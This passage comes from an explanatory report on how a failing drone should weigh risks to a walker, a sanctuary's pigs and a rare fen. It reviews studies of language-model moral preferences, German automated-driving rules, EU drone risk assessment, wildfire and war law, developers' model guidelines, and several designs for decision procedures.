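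If people think of a fen as they think of a painting, most would steer the drone into the fen to spare the pigs. But they may not think of it that way, because a fen supports other living things and, unlike a chair, may be impossible to replace. The question also compared objects only with more objects of the same kind. Someone could be willing to destroy ten paintings to save 100 and still think a painting is worth more than a pig.

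### What language models choose

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with human users on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) covered many more models, many of which strongly favoured humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, with gaps above 0.5. On some factors, certain models had a much stronger preference than people did, and others had the opposite preference.

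*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used up to 10,000 dilemmas per model and combined each model's nine gaps from the human average into a single distance. That distance can hide the gap on species, the result that matters here, because a model that differs from people by 0.3 only on species gets the same score as one that differs by 0.3 only on fitness.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues put Wilks's questions to seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, in versions from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In these questions, one boat carries humans, another carries dogs or pigs, and a rescuer can save only one boat. All seven models nearly always saved one human, even over 100 animals. Their preference for humans was markedly stronger than that of the adults in Wilks's study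 and far stronger than that of the children.

The models answered differently when the researchers described the victims' minds. In this dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease, and there was medicine for only one. When they had equal cognitive capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, meaning that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee had higher capacities, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two chose the midpoint. Human participants in an earlier study had favoured the human every time.

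Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models respond to cognitive capacity rather than to species as such. If so, the models saved the human from the sinking boat because they treated humans as having greater capacities than dogs and pigs. They also give a good reason to doubt this explanation. The disease questions drew attention to cognitive capacity, and the models might have given an irrelevant feature just as much weight if the questions had emphasised it instead. The original surveys were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers look fair.

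If the suggestion is right, it should worry people who care about humans with cognitive impairments. When both patients were human, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with higher capacities, while human participants did so only weakly. A model that isn't biased against chimpanzees can therefore still treat some humans worse than most people would. A drone that chose this way might put a baby in more danger than an adult.

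The models also treated farm animals differently from other animals. When researchers gave four models the start of a sentence about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows or chickens, the models continued it without objecting in 59.4 per cent of cases on average. When the sentence was about cats, dogs or dolphins, they objected 95 per cent of the time. A system built on such a model might protect dogs in a kennel more than pigs in a barn, but these sentence completions alone don't show that it would.

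On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, by contrast, the models were less speciesist than people. American participants had averaged about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism, and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. This is compatible with their choices in the boat dilemmas, because someone can deny that humans may use animals however they like and still rescue the human first.

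Newer models have largely replaced the ones tested, and the study found no steady trend across versions that would let us predict how current models behave. A system's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when it controls something. *HarvestBench* (2026) instead measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. We can score a program that recognises cats in photographs because each photograph either contains a cat or does not. Researchers have tried to test ethical behaviour in the same way, by scoring how closely a machine's choices match the Moral Machine data. A month after publishing the survey, three of its researchers, with others, proposed that machines could make ethical decisions by combining people's votes on dilemmas.

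*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) calls it a category mistake to score machines on these dilemmas. A high score shows that a machine agrees with the average respondent, not that its choices are right. Philosophers invented these cases to find out why we judge similar stories differently.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that agreement with the public is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but he thinks researchers often present agreement as if it were ethics. This could matter commercially if a company can call its vehicle ethical for scoring well on a set of dilemmas.

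LaCroix goes too far when he says that moral dilemmas have no right answers by design. Foot thought it obvious that the tram driver should steer towards the one person rather than the five. Some choices are easy enough to make good test questions. For example, a drone that could land in an empty field but chose the barn would fail any sensible test. But this is a good question because we are confident in the answer, and a survey adds little to that confidence.

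Dilemmas can also test whether software follows a rule its designers have chosen. Suppose they decide to minimise expected losses and set *w* at 0.1. That is above the break-even point of 1/15, so the drone should stay on course. If it steers into the barn, the software has a fault, whether or not 0.1 was the right weight.

### How much authority common intuitions have

Surveys would matter more to ethics if widely shared intuitions were evidence about what is right. McMahan holds that we should presume such intuitions are reliable unless we can explain them away, for example as products of self-interest or factual mistakes. It is hard to see how ethics could begin without some such presumption, since Singer and Regan also rely on intuitions.

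Kahane and Caviola consider an argument that the preference for humans does not deserve this trust:

1. The preference reflects concern for species membership, and its causes are group self-interest, a taste for dominance and discomfort about eating meat.
2. Species membership is irrelevant to moral status, and judgements with causes like these are unlikely to be accurate.
3. So the preference gives us no reason to think that humans matter more.

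They think the first premise is too sweeping, because the preference has many causes and some may be morally relevant. They conclude, more modestly, that humans may still have higher moral status than animals, but by a much smaller margin than most people believe.

The evidence offered for a connection with prejudice is a study of 257 people, in which those with more speciesist views also tended to be more racist (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist (0.41). These correlations are moderate and do not show that prejudice makes people put humans first. The second premise also assumes that Williams is wrong, since he thought people can reasonably favour humans for being human. Self-interest is a better reason for suspicion. People who eat pork benefit from believing that pigs matter little, and even Williams could admit that this might make them underestimate what a pig loses.

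The children's answers may differ from the adults' because adults have learned to ignore animals' interests, or because children do not yet understand why a human death is so serious. We would need some reason to trust the children more before using the difference as evidence that adults are biased.

There is also a political reason to consult the public, who will have to live beneath the drones. Awad and colleagues point out that people may refuse to accept machines whose rules they find offensive, though the researchers do not think public opinion should necessarily decide the rules. But everyone who answers the surveys is human, like the walker. The pigs cannot take part, and neither can people who might need the fen in 200 years.

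## What laws, operating rules and developers' documents put first

Governments have written rules for self-driving cars, drone flights, wildfires and war, but apparently none for a falling drone that must hit a person, a barn of pigs or a fen. The existing rules therefore apply only by analogy. Most of them settle what to do about the person, but few help with choosing between the pigs and the fen.

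### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

The clearest official ranking of people and animals comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives appointed by the transport minister. Rule 7 of its 20 rules gives human life top priority when a dangerous situation has become unavoidable. It requires programmers, as far as the technology allows, to program vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

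Personal injury includes harms much less serious than death, so preventing a cyclist's broken wrist takes priority over saving a dog's life. In the falling-drone case, rule 7 requires the drone to turn away from the footpath, even though the pigs are in no danger until it turns.

The rule sets no minimum likelihood of injury. But the commission also says that human life has "unconditional priority", which suggests that even a small risk to the walker is enough for the rule to apply. Someone could still argue that the rule covers only injuries a machine can predict with confidence, and steering into the barn would save the walker's life in only three cases out of ten.

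Rule 9 bans distinctions between people based on age, sex or physical or mental constitution. If two walkers were on different paths, a programmer could not make the drone steer towards the older one on the grounds that she had fewer years to live. The rule therefore bars comparing life-years to choose between people, though rule 7 can protect a single walker without that comparison.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving says that sentience makes animals worthy of protection but that they cannot have the same status as humans. It adds that when there is no risk of injury to people, protecting highly developed animals should always take priority over avoiding "simple (calculable) damage to property".

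Pigs presumably count as highly developed, so a drone that must hit either the barn or the fen should hit the fen if the fen is simple property. A land valuer could price the fen, and the price might be low because wet land is hard to farm, but it would leave out most of what an ecocentrist cares about. Neither the 20 rules nor the passage on animals ranks ecosystems, so it is unclear whether the commission meant simple property to include a fen.

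The commission considered a similar problem involving a road tanker. It admitted that preferring property damage to personal injury is doubtful if the damage could involve an oil spill or the collapse of a city's power grid. It seems to have been concerned mainly with people who might be hurt later, since it added that nobody can minimise injuries without estimating those that result from property damage. It adopted the rule anyway, because cars could follow it and the rule seemed likely to prevent the most accidents in most cases.

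Rule 7 is therefore partly a practical rule for emergencies. Someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a person's could support the rule for cars that can't reliably tell a pig from a bin bag. But the commission also calls human life the highest good, and that person might reject this claim about ultimate value.

The commission suggests that programming cars to minimise the number of human victims could be justified if this lowered everyone's risk equally before anyone knew who would be hurt. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. This argument can't justify putting humans before animals, because steering vehicles away from people and towards animals only increases the animals' risk. The commission therefore has to rely on the difference in status between humans and animals.

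### The German statute

Germany passed a law on self-driving vehicles in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), requires each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. If the vehicle cannot avoid damaging one of several legally protected interests, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. It may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics.

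The bill's explanatory notes cite rule 7, but the clause mentions neither animals nor injuries short of death. The walker still comes first because she might die. For the barn and the fen, the system must consider how important each interest is, but the clause provides no scale for this. The German constitution doesn't provide one either. Article 20a requires the state to protect both animals and the natural foundations of life, without ranking them.

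The bill also requires the keeper to maintain the vehicle's environmental compatibility, but this duty concerns upkeep, not the choice of what to hit. The keeper must store data about accidents, such as the vehicle's position and speed and the weather, but need not record the harms the software compared.

### Drone risk assessment in Europe

German road law does not cover drones. In the European Union, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the standard way to assess drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full aircraft certification. The current version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

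SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. The operator calculates a risk score from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living or working below. Parachutes and other precautions can then lower the score. The higher the score, the more evidence the operator must provide that the drone will stay under control.

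SORA's ground risk assessment considers only people. The method covers fatal injuries to third parties on the ground and in the air, and EASA expressly excludes environmental protection. EASA also excludes slow harms such as toxic emissions, so chemicals leaking from a crashed drone's battery into the fen would not count, even if people later drank the water.

The target leaves out animal deaths, as the falling-drone example shows. If every failure created a 0.3 risk of killing someone, the drones would reach the target at about one failure every 300,000 flight hours. If every failing drone instead steered into a barn like the one in the example, about 18 pigs would die each time, but no number of failures would exceed the target.

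SORA is mainly a method for planning flights, and it has no rule for choosing among the footpath, the barn and the fen once a drone is failing. But it does influence where drones fly, because a route over farmland or wetland has fewer people underneath and so scores better than one over a town. An operator can therefore reduce the measured risk by choosing a route that increases the risk to pigs and fens.

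EASA gives practical reasons for focusing on human deaths, so this focus doesn't mean that European regulators think only those deaths matter. EASA explains that deaths are well defined, easy to count and almost always reported. Damage to critical infrastructure is harder to measure, and countries differ in how seriously they take it, so it needs a separate assessment. A training text from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, still lists such damage as a third harm that SORA considers. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a set of slides, had already listed both environmental risk and risk to industrial infrastructure as outside the method.

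National authorities can fill some of the gap. They may consider other kinds of harm when they authorise a flight, and EASA's examples include environmental damage and financial loss. Article 15 of the EU's drone regulation also lets countries restrict flights over particular areas for environmental reasons, so an authority could keep drones away from the fen before anything goes wrong.

EASA's examples of other harms do not include harm to animals. An authority could add it, but if it doesn't, it might count harm to the pigs only as a financial loss to the sanctuary. By contrast, the German commission ranks animals but not ecosystems.

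### Wildfires in the United States

Federal wildfire policy in the United States puts protecting human life, including firefighters' lives, above all else. Officials used to rank property second and natural resources third, but a 1995 review put property and natural and cultural resources together in second place. Managers now choose among them based on the values at risk, human health and safety, and the cost of protection.

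If a fire threatened the walker, the barn and the fen, crews should therefore help the walker first. They would then compare the barn, which counts as property, with the fen, which counts as a natural resource, and neither would automatically come first.

Livestock usually counts as property and wild animals as natural resources, with no separate category for the pigs. Treating them as property works badly for a sanctuary, because its pigs are not for sale and may have almost no market value. A manager who went by price would give more protection to 20 pigs on their way to slaughter than to the sanctuary's pigs.

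Since 2011, the US Forest Service has banned pilots from dropping chemical fire retardant on waterways and mapped habitats of certain threatened species unless human life or public safety is at risk. If the fen were in one of these areas, a pilot could not drop retardant on it just to save the barn, but could do so if the sanctuary's staff were trapped inside and the retardant was likely to help them.

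A government can forbid a pilot to damage the fen without deciding whether that would be worse than letting the fire kill the pigs. The pilot could also drop water, so the ban doesn't require anyone to abandon the barn. For both reasons, the ban doesn't imply that a falling drone should hit the barn.

### Armed drones

The law of armed conflict applies to attacks, so it covers an armed drone whose missile might kill a passer-by, burn a barn or destroy a fen, but not a cargo drone with a failed motor.

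The main treaty on this subject is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. Its rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian objects are things that are not military targets, such as homes and farm buildings.

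The protocol bans methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, whatever the military advantage. Many lawyers also treat parts of the environment as civilian objects, so lesser damage still counts in the proportionality test, which weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. The statute of the International Criminal Court explicitly includes environmental damage in this test, but makes an attack a crime only if the commander knows that the damage will be widespread, long-term and severe, and clearly excessive.

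Destroying a small fen would probably not fall under the absolute ban, which applies only to damage that is widespread, long-term and severe. The loss of its peat could last for centuries, which is certainly long-term, and its total destruction might be severe, but lawyers often take "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres. The fen would then have only the weaker protection of proportionality. Its rarity might not help much, because the ban concerns the extent of the damage, not how many similar places remain.

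The legal position of animals is less clear. The protocol lists livestock, crops and drinking-water installations among the things civilians need to survive. This protects pigs as food, so it fits a farm better than a sanctuary. A lawyer could also treat the sanctuary's pigs as civilian property, or wild boar as part of the environment, but none of these categories takes account of how a pig suffers when it burns.

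Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, so it cannot by itself rank harm to humans, animals and ecosystems. Under a separate rule, a commander who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one whose attack is expected to cause the least danger to civilian lives and civilian objects. In practice, this would favour sparing a passer-by, but it does not rank a barn against a fen.

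### What AI developers ask of their models

Language models could also influence where a drone lands, as in the experiment in which a quadcopter used one to judge landing surfaces. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, including what they should give weight to.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to weigh, among many other things, the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. A sentientist therefore has a reason to expect Claude to take the pigs into account, but the constitution doesn't specify how much a pig's interests count relative to a person's. A fen counts under this item only if it has interests, which Cahen and other individualists deny. The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but killing animals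 and destroying habitats are not among them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, treats human safety as paramount. That supports protecting the walker, though the Spec is a general guide to a model's behaviour and not a rule for crashes. It doesn't rank animals against ecosystems. Under the Spec, OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. A drone company could therefore set its own ranking by telling the model to avoid livestock, or to avoid protected wetlands, and the model should normally comply.

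### Where each text sends the drone

The verdicts below apply each text by analogy where it does not cover drones directly.

| Text | Footpath | Barn or fen |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving | Avoid it | Fen, if it counts as simple property; otherwise no ruling |
| German law on self-driving vehicles | Avoid it | Weigh their importance; no scale |
| SORA | Plan routes to limit human deaths; no rule for the crash | No ruling; neither loss counts |
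| US wildfire policy | Protect the walker first | Compare values and costs; no fixed order |
| Additional Protocol I | Limit danger to civilians; no explicit order among the three | No ruling |
| Anthropic's constitution | No fixed ranking | Pigs' interests count if they matter morally; no ruling |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Protect the walker | No ruling, unless the developer gives one |

Only the German commission comes close to saying whether a drone should hit the barn or the fen, and its answer depends on treating the fen as ordinary property. A company could program its drones to hit the barn every time or the fen every time, and the choice would make no difference under SORA's ground-risk target.

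## Ways to write the three claims into a drone's decision procedure

The law may not settle whether a falling drone should hit the barn or the fen, but the company still has to program the drone to do something. The program needs estimates of what each crash would destroy and a rule for choosing where to crash.

### What a drone can detect

A drone can choose a landing site by classifying the ground and scoring each class for risk. The program in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) sorts the camera image into classes such as grass, pavement, cars and people. It scores grass 0 for risk, other vegetation 1, and vehicles and pedestrians 4. This program would probably treat a fen as one of the safest places to land, because sedges and moss cover it.

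Cameras can find both people and large animals in the open. Fernández-Mateo (2026), in *Compassionate Technologies and Vulnerable Animals*, reports that teams using drones with thermal cameras rescued 6,451 roe deer fawns from Swiss fields in 2025, and describes cameras at wind farms that recognise protected birds and stop the turbines. Fawns in dense vegetation are still hard to spot. A barn roof would hide the pigs, so the drone would need a register of livestock buildings to take them into account.

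A drone needs a habitat map to tell whether a fen is rare, because rarity depends on how many similar fens exist elsewhere, which a camera can't show. A blank area on the map may mean that surveyors found nothing or that nobody looked, and the software should record these two cases differently.

*A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) describes landing software that gives a language model satellite images and details of what is nearby. In one sample question, the model has to sort possible landing sites on a Thursday morning when there is a football match in the area. Engineers could presumably add a habitat map. But the system relies on other organisations' satellite images, and its model runs on remote computers, which delays the answer.

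The drone also needs probabilities. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) points out that a self-driving car can't apply a trolley rule without predicting who is present and how likely they are to die. The walker's 0.3 risk could mean that the drone is certain she is there and has a 0.3 chance of killing her, or that it has detected a shape with a 0.5 chance of being a person and a 0.6 chance of being killed if it is one. Both give an expected loss of 12 life-years, but in the latter case, another second of video might show that the shape is a signpost.

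A camera can't show that the walker has 40 years left to live, either. A designer would probably enter the same number of remaining years for everyone, which would also avoid favouring younger people.

### A weighted sum

Under the simplest rule, the drone converts all the losses into one unit and chooses the smallest. As before, *w* is the moral weight of pig welfare. Let *E* be the value of the whole fen in human life-years. The expected losses in life-years are 12 on the footpath, 180*w* in the barn and 0.5*E* in the fen, which has a 0.5 chance of being destroyed. Small changes to *w* and *E* can send the drone to any of the three sites.

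| *w* | *E* | Footpath | Barn | Fen | Where the drone goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 15 | Footpath |
| 0.05 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 15 | Barn |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 5 | Fen |

The drone stays on course whenever *w* is above 1/15 and *E* is above 24. Otherwise, it should hit the barn if *E* is more than 360*w* and the fen if *E* is less than that.

A weighted sum uses both numbers and probabilities, so it is sensitive to errors in either. In the first row, if the drone estimated the walker's risk at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the sum for the footpath would rise to 16 and the drone would turn towards the fen. A camera error can therefore affect the drone's choice as much as a disagreement about ethics can.

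People with different moral views can also choose the same value of *E*. An anthropocentrist might set it at 30 because the fen supplies clean water, while an ecocentrist might do so because the fen matters for its own sake. Designers should therefore write down what *E* covers, which also helps them avoid counting the same benefit twice.

### Leaving a term out

A designer who doesn't know what number to give the fen may prefer to leave it out. In a weighted sum, this is the same as setting *E* to zero. Damage to the fen then adds nothing to the total, so the drone will go there to avoid even a tiny risk to one pig. If the designer leaves out the pigs too, the barn and the fen will tie at zero, and the drone may choose between them by something irrelevant, such as which is closer.

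People can make this mistake by reusing software. Technology Networks' *Animal-Friendly Robots Now!* describes a 2015 design for a nature-photography drone that ignores humans, avoids harming flying birds and photographs skittish animals only from a suitable height. Ignoring humans may be sensible for photography, but in emergency-landing software the same instruction would give the walker's death zero weight.

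Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker's classification of the ways AI can harm animals includes unintended harm and missing out on benefits. If a drone hits a barn because its software has no entry for pigs, the harm to them is unintended. If the company could easily have added a livestock register but didn't, the pigs have also missed out on a benefit.

### Strict priority

A designer can rank the claims instead of weighting them. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype program for uncrewed aircraft that does this. In its general ranking, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. When the aircraft's normal plans fail, a planner suggests others and lists the concerns that each risks violating. The program compares the most serious violations first and uses lesser ones to break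 ties.

In one test, an aircraft low on fuel could land in a field with people, in a field with overhead power lines or on an empty public road. The program first ruled out the field with people. Both remaining sites put critical infrastructure at risk, but landing in the field with power lines also risked a collision with objects on the ground, so the program chose the road.

Under the general ranking, the falling drone should hit the fen, because hitting the footpath would risk harming a person and hitting the barn would risk harming animals. The ranking does not include ecosystems, so the fen counts at most as property.

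The program ignores how serious a violation is and how likely it is, so one pig counts the same as a thousand, and a small risk counts the same as a large one. Suppose the walker's chance of dying were 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would be 0.004 life-years, or about a day and a half, but a rule that gave people strict priority would still send the drone into the fen, with a 50% chance of destroying the fen. If the rule also ranked ecosystems above animals, the drone would hit the barn instead and kill about 18 pigs.

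A designer could rank expected losses instead of simple violations, but the lower-ranked claims would then almost never matter. Suppose hitting the barn has a two-in-a-million chance of killing a keeper, and hitting the fen has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a birdwatcher. The drone must hit the fen, however rare it is and however few pigs are in the barn. Rounding both risks to zero would let the pigs and the fen count, but the designer would then be setting a threshold below which the drone ignores risks to people, perhaps without noticing.

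Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, demanding absurd sacrifices, or permitting each of two acts while forbidding both together. This is a problem whichever claim comes first. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* considers such priorities for severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. If a designer gave a rare fen the same priority, the drone would have to leave the walker at a 30% risk of death to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to the fen.

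### A limit on human risk

A designer can keep the drone from prioritizing tiny risks by setting a risk limit. For example, the drone could rule out any site where someone's chance of dying is above 0.01 and then use a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

The filming drone in *CineWild* (2025) has a similar design, though its limit protects animals. The software keeps the drone at least a minimum safe distance from any animal. Beyond that distance, it adds a penalty wherever the drone's noise might still disturb the animal. A filming drone can usually stay within a fixed limit by backing away. For a falling drone, every landing site may be over the limit, for example if a keeper is in the barn and a botanist is in the fen. It then needs another rule, such as choosing the site with the lowest risk to humans.

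The main problem arises near the limit. The following results assume that *w* is 0.1 and *E* is 30, so the harm is 18 for the barn and 15 for the fen.

| Walker's chance of dying | Her expected loss | Weighted sum alone | Limit of 0.01, then weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0099 | 0.396 | Footpath | Footpath |
| 0.0101 | 0.404 | Footpath | Fen |
| 0.3 | 12 | Footpath | Fen |
| 0.4 | 16 | Fen | Fen |

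Between the first two rows, the walker's expected loss rises by 0.008 life-years, about three days, but the second rule's penalty for the crash jumps from 0.396 to 15.

A weighted sum also has a switching point, at a risk of 0.375. There, the footpath and the fen score the same, so a slightly wrong estimate does little harm by the designer's own weights. Near the 0.01 limit, an equally small error could put the fen at risk for almost no benefit to the walker. The limit could also tempt a company to favour risk estimates just below it.

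Exposing a person to a high enough risk may wrong her, as someone who believes in constraints might reply, but it is hard to believe that the wrong appears suddenly between 0.0099 and 0.0101. The designer could instead count every human life-year ten times. The drone would then leave the footpath when the walker's risk rose above 0.0375, without any sudden jump in how much that risk counts. But a large enough loss elsewhere could still outweigh a high risk to a person, which the designer may have wanted the limit to prevent.

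A limit can also lead to Huemer's problem of pairs. If two drones fail over the same path and each gives a walker a 0.006 chance of dying, each risk is below the limit, but her combined risk is about 0.012. The designer has to specify whether the limit applies to each failure or to the total risk the company's drones impose on one person in a year.

### Keeping the three losses separate

A program doesn't have to convert the losses into one unit. It can store them as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. If the entries are human life-years, pig life-years and the chance of losing the fen, the options are:

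- Footpath: (12, 0, 0)
- Barn: (0, 180, 0)
- Fen: (0, 0, 0.5)

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. A ploughed field with nobody in it would have entries of (0, 0, 0) and would dominate all three sites. A barn with 20 pigs would dominate an otherwise identical barn with 30. But no site dominates another among the footpath, barn and fen, so the program needs a further rule to choose between them.

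Dominance is also too strict to use without some tolerance. Suppose the ploughed field carries a one-in-a-million risk that the drone will kill someone with 40 years to live. The field's vector is then (0.00004, 0, 0), so it no longer dominates the barn, which is slightly better for humans. Almost everyone would still choose the field. The designer could treat such tiny differences as zero, but would again have to set a threshold.

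Vectors make the effect of leaving out damage to the fen especially clear. With entries only for people and pigs, the footpath is (12, 0), the barn is (0, 180) and the fen is (0, 0). The fen then dominates the other two, so a designer who left out the damage to it because it couldn't be compared with harm to people or pigs would have made the fen the best place to crash.

Storing the losses separately is useful even when the drone chooses by some other rule, because reviewers who disagree with the designer's weights can apply their own to the same record. A combined loss of 12 would not show whether the drone harmed a person or a herd of pigs.

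### Value-based argumentation

Designers can also represent the reasons for a choice instead of the size of the losses. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2002, each argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack promotes a more important value. Designers can then reorder the values to see which conclusions change.

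Suppose the drone can reach only the footpath and the barn. A designer might enter four arguments:

- A: Steer into the barn, because the walker may die. (Human life)
- B: Stay on course, because about 18 pigs would die in the barn. (Animal life)
- C: The pigs are outdoors during the day, so steering into the barn would not harm them. (Animal life)
- D: The sanctuary has reported that all 20 pigs are indoors today. (Animal life)

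A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Nothing attacks D, so it survives whichever value comes first, and it defeats C because C and D promote the same value. If human life comes first, A defeats B and the drone should steer. If animal life comes first, B defeats A and the drone should stay on course. People who disagree about where the drone should go can still agree that C is a bad argument.

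*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) applies this method to a self-driving car in a tunnel. A drunk driver has moved into the car's lane. If the car continues, its passenger and the drunk driver will die, and if it turns, it will kill a motorcyclist. Whether it should turn depends on whether consequentialism ranks above or below deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Either ranking defeats the argument that the drunk driver, if spared, could cause another accident, because that accident is uncertain while the motorcyclist's death is certain.

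Adding the fen complicates the drone's arguments because an attack in this framework connects only two arguments, and the drone can avoid any two of the three sites but not all three. "Avoid the footpath" doesn't conflict with "avoid the barn" if the drone can hit the fen, so the designer would need separate arguments for landing at each site.

The method also has the weakness of strict priority unless an argument includes the size of a risk. If human life comes first, A defeats B even when the walker's risk is 1 in 10,000. The designer could add an argument, also based on human life, that steering would save the walker only a day and a half of life on average. But somebody would have to set a limit for when that argument applies.

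### Annotated decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) proposes writing the reasons beside each question, which can concern morality, economic efficiency or operational safety. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that asks whether something is in its way, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. A cat is too large to suck up, but the robot should stop for a ladybird.

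Bendel suggests that the robot could recognise a ladybird by combining its colour, its spots and an image of the whole animal. If the robot used only colour and spots, it might mistake a piece of pizza for a ladybird and stop.

A tree for the falling drone might begin like this:

| Question | Action if yes | Reasons written beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the drone reach a site with no people, animals or mapped habitat? | Land there | Moral: it probably harms nobody. Economic: it avoids paying for damage. |
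| Is someone's chance of dying above 0.01 at some sites but not others? | Rule out the sites above the limit | Moral: people should not face a high risk when there is an alternative. |
| Is a rare habitat one of the remaining sites? | Compare it with the others using *E* and *w* | Moral: its loss may be permanent. Safety: the map may be out of date. |

The order of the questions in a decision tree can matter as much as the reasons. If the tree first ruled out every rare habitat, the fen would have priority over the walker, even if that priority appeared in none of the notes.

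Bendel doesn't think household machines need a universal ethics. Owners can choose what their vacuum cleaners spare, much as shoppers can choose organic food. Technology Networks reports that an owner could set the robot to spare ladybirds but remove unwanted species. This approach is much less suitable for a cargo drone, because the walker, the sanctuary's staff and the people who drink water from the fen would face the consequences of settings they hadn't chosen.

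### Looking for a harmless option

With all these methods, the drone chooses among the options it has found, and it may have missed a better one. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) defines a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which an agent knows of several options that each violate a moral requirement, and is not immediately aware of one that satisfies every requirement. Such an option may or may not exist.

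The first example is a person in the cockpit of a runaway train, with ten seconds to decide whether to divert it from five workers to one. The cockpit may have other levers, one of which might stop the train. The second example is a military drone that could kill a terrorist before he murders twelve people, but the strike would also kill four civilians nearby. If the drone's software evaluates only whether to fire, it will never search for a way to draw the terrorist away from the civilians.

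An agent can search by thinking through more plans or by acting to learn more. Kasenberg and colleagues think it should usually keep searching for as long as it safely can, but stop in time to carry out the best plan it has found.

For a falling drone, that deadline depends on the moral weights. Suppose it will hit the ground in 20 seconds and can't reach the fen after 12 seconds or the barn after 15. If *w* is 0.1 and *E* is 10, the best option it has found is the fen, so it must stop looking for an empty field by the 12th second. If *w* is 0.05 and *E* is 30, the best option is the barn, and it can keep looking until the 15th second. If the best option is the footpath, it doesn't need to reserve any time for steering.

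The drone could also sound a siren, just as the person in the train could shout and wave at the workers. If the warning cut the walker's risk from 0.3 to 0.1, her expected loss would fall from 12 to 4. With *w* at 0.05 and *E* at 30, the footpath would then be better than the barn, where the loss is 9. But the drone would have to check whether she had moved before relying on the warning. Other ways of searching, such as using the last of the battery to climb for a better view, could make things worse.

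### Many flights

A company also distributes harm when it plans routes. Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) quotes the psychologist Azim Shariff on a self-driving car travelling between a truck and a bicycle lane. Moving slightly closer to the bicycles will make no difference on most journeys, but over millions of journeys more cyclists and fewer passengers will die. Shariff and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

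Suppose a company makes 100,000 flights a year, and one in 10,000 fails while crossing the area around the footpath, barn and fen, or about ten a year. If every flight follows the footpath and the drones can't steer when they fail, about three walkers will die each year.

The fen is different because a drone can destroy it only once. If each crash independently has a 0.5 chance of destroying it, the chance that *n* crashes destroy it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With *E* at 30, the costs are as follows.

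| Crashes | All on the footpath | All in the same fen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 120 | About 30 |

A designer using these figures would keep a single failing drone on the footpath but route ten expected failures over the fen. These choices are consistent because each crash on the footpath endangers someone, whereas later crashes in the fen may hit something that earlier ones have already destroyed. But this policy could turn the fen into a dumping ground for drones. *E* should also rise as similar fens disappear, or many such choices could wipe out the habitat.

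The totals also don't show how the company spreads the risk among people. Three expected deaths a year might mean a very small risk for each of thousands of occasional walkers, or a much larger one for a few people who use the path every day. Many people would consider the second distribution unfair even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

Planners can also avoid the choice by routing flights over land where a crash would do little harm. If a longer route over ploughed fields doubled the number of failures to 20 but nearly all the failed drones landed in bare soil, that route would be better for walkers, pigs and the fen. *What About Applied Fairness?* similarly argues that the best scenario for cars is one in which the dilemma never arises.

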